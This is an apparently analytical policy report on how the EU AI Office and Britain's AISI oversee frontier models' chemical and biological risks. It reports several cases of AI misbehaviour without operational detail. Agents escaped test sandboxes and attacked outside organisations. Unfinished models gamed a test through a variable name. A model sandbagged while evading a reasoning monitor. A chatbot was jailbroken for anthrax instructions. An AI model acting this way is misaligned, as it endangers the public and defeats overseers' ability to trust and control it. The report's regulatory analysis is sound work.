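The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out the AI Office's power to evaluate a model but leaves the details of access to a separate regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides those details. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

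The regulation lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider must also remove any restriction that would materially impede the evaluation. This gives the Commission a strong argument for demanding a version of Heron without biological filters. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging, which could be valuable in biology because a tester's questions might reveal which routes to a weapon a government worries about most.

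Finding suitable testers may be harder than getting access to models. When the Commission judges whether outside experts are independent, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Few groups know both biosecurity and AI testing well, and developers hire some of them to test models before release. A strict reading of this rule would exclude some of the best-qualified people.

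#### Safeguards, restriction and withdrawal

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses such a request can face a fine.

The Commission can require better safeguards only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. For Heron, the AI Office or its experts would have to show, for instance, that the biological filters are easy to bypass and that the answers they block would be useful to an attacker. Oddly, the article does not repeat this condition for withdrawing a model, a much more drastic step, and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence.

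A provider can avoid an order by offering its own improvements, which the Commission can make legally binding and so close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. Such settlements may be the most realistic way for the EU to get stronger biological safeguards, because a provider can usually improve a filter faster than the Commission can complete a case.

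The July regulation adds a faster power, which has no close equivalent in Britain. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, for example, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market.

The Commission can use this power only if it has at least a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law, so a dangerous test result is not enough by itself. It must also know about the problem in time. Because a provider only has to deliver its Model Report by the day of release, the Commission is more likely to stop a model shortly after launch than before it. A provider might also challenge the power in court, because the Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines do not mention interim measures.

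### How large could a fine be?

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, withholds information, gives misleading answers, denies access to a model or fails to carry out a required measure. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover *T*:

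maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. If Heron's provider had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €60 million. A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could face a fine of €15 million, more than a third of its annual sales. Christoph estimates the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

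Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% for companies that withhold information or refuse access, and Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions fines of up to 7%. Neither figure appears in the official text of Article 101, which sets the same maximum for all these offences.

Whether a maximum fine of €60 million would deter Heron's provider depends on what it could gain by breaking the rules. Suppose Heron would bring in €30 million a month in the EU, a quarter of it profit, and the company could launch two months earlier by skipping a required laboratory trial. It would gain €15 million in profit. If it saw a one in four chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected cost would also be €15 million, so the fine would barely deter it. Losing the European market would hurt the company more. If the Commission made it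 withdraw Heron for six months, it would lose €180 million in sales, three times the maximum fine.

Fast growth also weakens the deterrent, because the maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover. If the provider's sales tripled to €6 billion in the year of the decision, the maximum would still be €60 million, or 1% of that year's sales.

Fining a company would take time because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

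### What has the AI Office done since August?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so the date of 29 August given in some accounts can't be correct.

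Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Accounts differ on how many had to answer questions about safety. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright and only some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Mätzler likewise says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

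The safety questions covered several subjects:

- how companies protect their models against theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The question about outside recommendations could give AISI's advice more weight. A developer that ignored a British warning about its biological filters might now have to explain why to the AI Office, and could be fined for a misleading answer.

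#### The agent incidents

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

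These requests came in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), after the general ones from August. The Commission wanted more details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's exemption for pre-release research and testing applies to them. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

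Much may depend on whether the models were already on sale, because a company that runs a risky experiment with a model it already sells would have a weaker defence. If the models were unreleased, the Commission would need another argument. It could argue that the experiment was "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. But the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent that escapes from a simulated environment is hard to fit into that definition.

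The outcome will also matter for biological risk, because before release developers often run biological tests on versions without the usual refusals. If the exemption covers everything that goes wrong in such tests, the AI Office could not fine a company that carelessly let an unprotected version get out.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission has not fined anyone under these rules, and there is no public sign that it has ordered a company to change or withdraw a model.

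Enforcement of the AI Act is not unusually slow. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks they still had an effect because platforms saw that the Commission was willing to investigate them.

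#### Has any of this concerned chemical or biological risk?

None of the subjects Virkkunen has described publicly is specific to chemical or biological weapons, though her questions about theft, external evaluation and monitoring are relevant to them. Monitoring, for instance, may reveal a user who is trying to make a toxin. The additional questions about Article 55 may also have covered CBRN risk, which that article requires providers to assess. But computer break-ins led to the known company-specific requests.

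The Scientific Panel's agenda has been similar. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models that escape human control, methods of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. The AI Office also has authority over biological risk, but it has had more urgent cases.

The AI Office may not have the staff to pursue many subjects at once. Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 employees work on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. The unit has to cover every systemic risk, not only CBRN. AISI has roughly 100 staff and a similarly wide remit, but it doesn't have to build legal cases. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models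 by 2030.

### Does EU law delay new models?

If strict rules discouraged companies from launching models in Europe, that would be a drawback of the EU's approach. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares release dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States and uses public sources to look for the causes of any differences.

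Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. The four-percentage-point difference amounts to about 15 releases over eight years. The difference varies by company. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, the highest rates of the four companies.

The most capable models usually reached Britain and the EU without delay. Britain never waited for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The EU waited once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked highest and its web app arrived 71 days late, but European developers could use the model through its API from the day of the American launch.

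Regulation seems to delay AI releases. Counting the EU and Britain separately, GovAI found 68 delayed or withheld releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more problems than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release.

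Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the text of the law can't explain much of the difference in delays between them. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. The AI Office could cause similar delays if it didn't make clear what counts as an adequate biological test. Virkkunen told Reuters that regulators were giving companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow.

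The study can't show the effect of enforcing the AI Act, because its data end in May 2026, more than two months before enforcement began. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study period. GovAI found no delays for models released publicly in the first five months of 2026, but in that period OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of their models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation.

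The study's method could also miss the delays that matter most for biological safety. GovAI measured how much later a model reached Europe than the United States. If Heron's provider spent an extra month on biological tests to satisfy the EU and then launched everywhere on the same day, the study would record no delay. The extra month would burden the company and its customers, but it would also be evidence that the law had made the company test more thoroughly, which is one of the law's purposes.

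## Which approach gives better information about chemical and biological capability?

AISI probably learns more than the AI Office about the biological capabilities of the models it can examine closely, because it designs and runs its own tests. The AI Office should receive information about more models, and more regularly, but developers write most of it. There is too little public evidence to tell which authority knows more about chemical capabilities.

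OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because both AISI and the AI Office could get information about it. AISI tested the model before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, a month after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

### What could each authority know about GPT-6 Astra?

| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tested cyber behaviour and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. Not public: any biological or chemical results. | Was due a notification with the estimated training compute, but no test results. Not public: the notification. |
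| At release | Could compare OpenAI's system card with its own findings. | Was due a Model Report with OpenAI's full results. Not public: the report. |
| Since release | Published more cyber findings. Not public: any further biological or chemical work. | Is due an update if something undermines OpenAI's reasoning. Not public: any such update, or any biological or chemical evaluation by the Office. |

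AISI had good access but little time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute tested the model before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports AISI's results on monitoring, with a warning that limited time reduced the depth of the analysis. AISI could not complete the monitoring tests in which the model works as an agent. The card's chapter on biological and chemical capability includes only one outside tester, SecureBio.

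AISI's chemical and biological team usually reports to companies and governments in private, so AISI may still have known before the launch how Astra did on the team's question sets. It may instead have spent the little time it had on other subjects. The public record is consistent with both explanations.

The AI Office probably knew almost nothing about Astra's biological capabilities before the launch. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so its Model Report was due by the day Astra reached the EU market, presumably 3 September. If the Office granted the Code's extension of 15 business days, the full report was due by 24 September. The report should have included SecureBio's findings, as far as confidentiality allowed.

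Some of the most useful material is missing from the system card. OpenAI analysed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and showed them only to selected third parties because they could help an attacker. The card also summarises an internal OpenAI report on its safeguards. The AI Office has a good case for seeing the scenarios and the full report, since the Code requires risk scenarios and evidence that safeguards work. It is not public whether the Office has seen them.

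### What do OpenAI's own tests show?

OpenAI rates Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, which means the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It does not rate the model "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could do all the work without human help. The "High" rating relies partly on four sets of questions about laboratory problems.

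| Question set | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, partly with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On three of the sets, the threshold is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts exceed. On the tacit knowledge set, it is the score the experts' most common answers would get.

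Astra scored far above the threshold in virology but below it on published protocols, even with every refusal counted as correct. A developer that had tested only on the published protocols could have reported that the model was below the threshold. Providers choose their own tests under the EU's Code, so the AI Office has to know the field well enough to notice which tests are missing.

On the tacit knowledge set, Astra scores well below the threshold or above it depending on how the tester treats refusals. Its score corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60, or 54 if refusals count as correct, so it refused or avoided 16 questions. If the calculation leaves those out, as SecureBio's does, the score is 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI published both of the figures in the table and based its conclusion on the more cautious one.

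SecureBio's testing provides a check on the virology result. On the same kind of questions, Astra scored 57.8% with refusals excluded. OpenAI's own figures would give about 60% by that method. The two results are close, so this comparison gives no sign that OpenAI made its model look less capable than it was.

Astra's results are harder to interpret for the "Critical" level. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's biological design tests. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a protein affect its function, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that choosing one was difficult. The conclusion that Astra is not "Critical" therefore depends on OpenAI's judgement as well as Astra's scores.

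A flaw in an older test shows why a regulator may need more than the results. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a variable name in the test software. OpenAI discovered the problem by reading transcripts and has retired the test. The Code guarantees the AI Office five random samples, and these could easily have contained no sign of the problem.

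Low scores are also less reassuring if a model can deliberately underperform. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperformed in its biological tests. But if Astra had done so, OpenAI thinks it probably could not have detected this reliably. AISI's testers would have the same difficulty detecting deliberate underperformance.

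None of the eight tests is about chemistry. OpenAI gives priority to biology because a biological attack could do more harm, and it uses the biological results to rate the whole category. That may be a sensible use of limited time, but it makes a chemical rating of "High" very weak evidence about Astra's capability with chemical weapons. AISI at least has a chemistry question set. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for any chemical results it has.

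### Do companies' reports support their conclusions?

The EU's approach depends on reports like OpenAI's. In August 2025, researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and other organisations published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for assessing how such reports present the results of chemical and biological question sets and similar tests. Its 28 criteria cover details such as how many questions a test has, which version of the model the company tested, whether safeguards were on, how well human experts did, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

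After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin and her co-authors wrote the standard because companies' reports often left out such basic facts. Some companies, for instance, had reported only results with safeguards switched on, which may make a model look harmless until someone finds a jailbreak.

Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the best-documented test in each report, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of what evidence would have refuted its conclusions.

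Such omissions can change how a reader understands a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio required them to find all the correct answers, which is much harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement. (SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI released the o3 report.)

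Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and did not report how well experts did. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model.

I would not use this study to judge the reports of late 2026. It covers only three reports from spring 2025, and its authors had helped write the standard they applied. They also chose unusually open companies, so the average report at the time was probably worse. Reporting has improved since then, at least at OpenAI. The Astra card uses the harder virology format, states a threshold for each test and describes the experts who provided the comparison scores.

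The AI Office should also get more information than the public does, because a Model Report has to cover the three things missing from all the reports Reed and colleagues examined. If providers follow these requirements properly, the AI Office should be able to see whether a provider's conclusions follow from its evidence.

However, a company could get full marks on the STREAM checklist by completely describing a badly designed test, because the checklist is meant to assess only the reporting. For example, Anthropic openly reported its comparison of ten chemists, but the study was too small to show much. To find out more, the AI Office would have to ask for a better study or run its own tests on the model.

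### Can outsiders check AISI's findings?

The main weakness of the British approach is that outsiders see little of the evidence. Readers cannot test most of the Frontier AI Trends Report's findings on chemistry and biology. The report may still have been the "most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on AI's progress, as Jade Leung of AISI described it in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

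The STREAM checklist is for reports on single models, so it isn't a fair test of AISI's report on general trends, but it helps show what is missing. AISI gives the size of its question sets, the experts' scores and the number of attempts per task, normally ten. It does not identify the models, so readers can't tell which safeguards were active or whether a developer's own results agree with AISI's. AISI also warns that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

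A demonstration for journalists in the spring of 2026 had the same limits. The New York Times watched four AISI experts use thousands of automated prompts to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. Readers learned that its safeguards had failed, but not whether the instructions would have worked.

AISI also decides which subjects to publish on. It has published detailed findings about Astra's cyber behaviour under the model's name, but nothing about its biological capability. AISI may have found nothing alarming, found something too sensitive to publish, or not run the tests. Foreign governments and independent scientists can't tell which, and they can't easily correct mistakes in results they haven't seen.

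The STREAM standard suggests that when a company has to leave out sensitive details, an independent body such as AISI could examine them and publish a statement on whether the testing was sound. This partial solution could also work for governments. AISI could ask an outside group of scientists with security clearance to do the same for its own results. Outsiders would then no longer have to rely on the institute's word alone, and no dangerous details would be revealed.

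### Who can interpret the evidence?

AISI has the stronger team for this subject, though only part of it works on weapons. It employs former weapons inspectors and public health researchers, and it works with government scientists who have access to classified information. Apart from senior leaders, employees can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times. That is far less than AI companies pay, and some staff gave up offers worth millions.

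The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people and many new models to deal with. OpenAI alone released four models in its GPT-6 series between 3 September and 17 November. Even if the company could treat some of them as similar to earlier ones, someone at the Office has to check whether that is justified. Christoph cites Pour Demain's target of at least 160 staff, which is more than four times the unit's present size.

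The Office can draw on the Scientific Panel, but the European Commission describes its members as AI experts, not weapons specialists, and the lead scientific adviser comes from a computer science department. These experts can judge whether a company ran a test properly and whether a model might have cheated, but only a virologist or a chemist can judge whether a better score would bring someone closer to a weapon.

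The AI Office's contract for CBRN evaluations could provide that knowledge. How much the Office learns will depend on whether the contractor tests the models itself, with safeguards switched off, or only reviews companies' documents. The public record of GPT-6 Astra does not show that a contractor for the Office has tested the model.

The shortage of qualified testers affects developers, AISI and the AI Office. SecureBio wrote the virology test that OpenAI uses, and tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before their release. It also worked with AISI to develop a test of coding agents, and two of its scientists helped write the STREAM standard. If SecureBio has misjudged which skills matter for a biological attack, the same mistake could affect the evidence that OpenAI, AISI and the AI Office use. The EU's rule on recent contracts with developers might also make it hard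 for the AI Office to hire SecureBio as an independent expert.

### How do the two approaches compare on each criterion?

| Criterion | Which approach gives better information? |
|---|---|
| Depth of testing | Britain for biology; no verdict for chemistry |
| Share of developers covered | EU |
| Timing | Britain, when AISI has access |
| Independence from the developer | Britain |
| Comparability across models | Britain within government; neither for the public |
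| Continuity after release | EU on paper; no verdict yet in practice |
| What the public learns | Britain, narrowly |

#### Depth

British testing gives better information about biological capability, because AISI has gone beyond question sets to laboratory checks and studies of novices. The Code does not require companies to do the same, and the AI Office has not announced any such studies of its own. In chemistry, there is too little evidence from either side to judge which approach is better. The conclusion about biology may not hold for Astra, because nobody outside government and OpenAI knows whether AISI tested it.

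#### Coverage

EU law covers every developer with a sufficiently capable model on the European market. AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did with Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, so it is not limited to its partners. But if the developer of a closed model refuses access, AISI can do little more than test the public version. AISI names too few of the models it has tested for outsiders to calculate what share of the market its testing covers.

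#### Timing

SecureBio says in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it got access to Astra's successor on 26 October, 22 days before the launch. It asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's biological filters off, an early version refused only 2% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this within days, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the weakness, but it would have mattered if someone had got past the filters.

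AISI can give developers this kind of warning, whereas a report that reaches the AI Office on the day of release comes too late. But AISI missed Mythos 5.1 altogether, and early access can be very short. SecureBio had only a week with GPT-5.5 in April. Its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra came 15 working days after it first got access, still fewer than the 20 that the Code gives as an example of adequate testing time.

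#### Independence

AISI chooses its own tests and has nothing to sell. But it depends on developers for access, which may affect what it publishes more than what it finds. The AI Office starts from documents written by companies that want to sell the model. The Code's requirement for external evaluators reduces this conflict of interest, particularly if the evaluators control their own methods and have a published standard for independence, as SecureBio says it does. The developer still selects the evaluators, gives them access and decides how long they have.

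#### Comparability

AISI has given many models the same questions, so its staff can compare the models directly. The AI Office receives reports from developers that use different tests and different definitions of danger. OpenAI rates Astra "High". Anthropic assesses whether a model crosses a threshold called CB-2, which concerns help for experts and new weapons, and *BioTIER* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.8 does not cross it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the model's effect on biological and chemical weapons risk as "Limited". These labels don't form a common scale, so the AI Office can't use them to rank the models.

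Using the same outside tests would make results easier to compare. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), major AI companies already use that test of biological agents before release, and Beam's developer used several of SecureBio's question sets. But developers do not all use the same testers. xAI, for example, works with LatchBio. The test settings also have to match, as the two virology scores for o3 show.

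At present the best public comparisons come from SecureBio. In its refusal test, Astra refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95% compared with 99%. Neither AISI nor the AI Office publishes figures like these for named models in biology.

#### Continuity

Under the Code's six-month cycle, the first regular update of Astra's Model Report would be due in early March 2027. OpenAI may never submit it, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and may no longer count the older model among its most capable. The AI Office would then have a report on the successor, but perhaps no regular update on a model that people were still using.

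AISI has no right to such updates, but it keeps testing models after their release. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports tests of both models on a simulated company network. There is no comparable public work on their biological capabilities. After four months of EU enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the legal duties produce better information than AISI's continued testing.

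#### What the public learns

Britain's approach gives slightly better information because the Frontier AI Trends Report provides public figures on biology and a few on chemistry. Its most recent figures are for models from October 2025. The EU's Model Reports should be more detailed and more recent, but they are confidential. Almost everything the public knows about GPT-6 Astra's biological capability comes from OpenAI and SecureBio.

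## Should Britain make testing compulsory?

Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models. It has been in government since July of that year, under two prime ministers, but has not introduced a bill. Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing because he thought Britain could lose access to the best models as a result.

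### What happened to the promised bill?

MPs complained within months of AISI's creation that it depended on developers' goodwill. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers.

Labour's manifesto that year promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, contained a similar commitment, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. Officials then began to draft a bill on the public safety risks of frontier AI. One reason for such a bill, given in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, is that Britain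 relies on existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, and many of them lack the money, powers and technical expertise to do it. The think tank thought frontier models might need a more centralised approach.

Keir Starmer left office in July 2026 without having introduced the bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 does let ministers make regulations on AI safety, but this power mainly concerns illegal AI-generated content, and Rough found that ministers had not used it by mid-October. The power looks like a poor basis for biological testing, because such testing examines what a model can do before anyone has generated anything illegal.

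The government argued for going slowly. Its witness told a parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit AI and that the state should first build its own expertise, as it had with AISI (UK Parliament transcript). A critic in the House of Lords answered in June 2026 that waiting had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, demanded immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It wanted a new AI safety law and an oversight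 body "with teeth", according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

Narayan (2026) did not commit himself in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied writing to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. A few days later he argued that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences, as Stan (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. By early October the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

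The security measures of that autumn did not address compulsory testing. MI5 opened its AI Threat Assessment Centre, and the government announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Both should help the state notice and handle problems, but neither places a duty on developers.

### What does the Commons committee want?

Byrne's committee began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members, including Byrne, belong to the governing party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report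 as opposition politics.

The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules. The table applies them to Heron, the invented model used earlier, assuming that Heron is good at biology and its developer wants to sell it in Britain.

| Gap identified by the committee | What it could mean for Heron |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | The developer decides how much biological uplift is too much |
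| No statutory power over access to models | AISI can test Heron before release only if the developer agrees |
| No independent verification of safety claims | No outsider has to check the claim that Heron gives novices little help |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | The company writes its own rules for staff who use a version without biological filters |
| No safety evidence before release | The developer doesn't have to show that the filters work |
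| No mandatory incident reporting | The developer has no AI-specific duty to report a near miss |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers can't stop the launch because of an AISI finding |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | The developer can publish Heron's weights for anyone to copy |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Victims of an attack might get nothing from the developer |
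| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An employee who reveals a misleading biological test may lose their job |

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee doesn't think any single law could close all of these gaps. It proposes targeted rules for known risks, "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm", digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also wants regulation to become more flexible, which partly answers the worry about static rules. Parliament could put the duty to test in a statute and let AISI or a regulator update the tests.

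Three of the gaps matter most for compulsory testing, and a government could close one without closing the others.

The smallest change would be a legal power to require access to models. AISI could do what it does now, but a developer that wanted to sell Heron in Britain could no longer decline to give AISI access. To be useful for biology, the power would have to cover a version of Heron without the usual refusals of dangerous requests.

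A duty to provide safety evidence before release would go further, because it would shift the burden of proof to the developer. In the earlier invented trial with 80 novices, the confidence interval for the uplift ran from about 0.8 to 3.7. Suppose the law treated a tripling of novices' success as unacceptable. The interval lies mostly below 3 but extends above it, so AISI could not prove that Heron exceeded the limit, and the developer could not prove that Heron stayed under it. With trials as small as the ones researchers have run so far, the outcome could depend more often on who has the burden of proof than on the data.

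The power to halt a release is the hardest to design, because somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. The committee wants the government to make that decision, informed by scientists and accountable to Parliament. This is reasonable, since the decision is about what dangers a society should accept. But if a minister blocked Heron because of a secret AISI finding, the developer would probably go to court, and the government would have to defend evidence it normally keeps private.

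### The AISI letter and the Prime Minister's answer

AISI's directors increased the pressure on Andy Burnham when they wrote to him on 29 November. De Zoete and Burnikell said that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" how far it would go. In a passage quoted by Reuters, they added that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

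In these passages AISI describes problems but does not ask for a testing law, which is unsurprising because it depends on developers for access and on ministers for its budget. Still, its point about safety techniques is relevant to whether testing should be compulsory. If filters that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones, a good test result for one model is little reason to skip testing its successor.

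Burnham responded the next day with four principles for the "Manchester Compact", an international agreement he wants the G20 countries to reach during Britain's presidency in 2027. Humans should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. And AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript Byrne published.

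The second and third principles are close to what Byrne's committee had asked for, and Byrne welcomed them, but Burnham wants to achieve them differently. At home he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. A £500 million Budget allocation will pay for model testing, but also for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

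Byrne asked Burnham how far companies would accept this, and pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in a recent outside evaluation. Burnham replied that his principles drew on conversations with the companies, some of which had become worried and wanted governments to intervene. That makes an agreement more likely, but it doesn't settle what happens when an evaluator and a company disagree about what the public should learn.

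The timetable is also a problem, because the Manchester summit is not due until November 2027 and OpenAI released four models in its GPT-6 series in less than three months of 2026. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, and Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he has kept open the option of introducing protections before the negotiations end.

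### Metreweli and Reynolds

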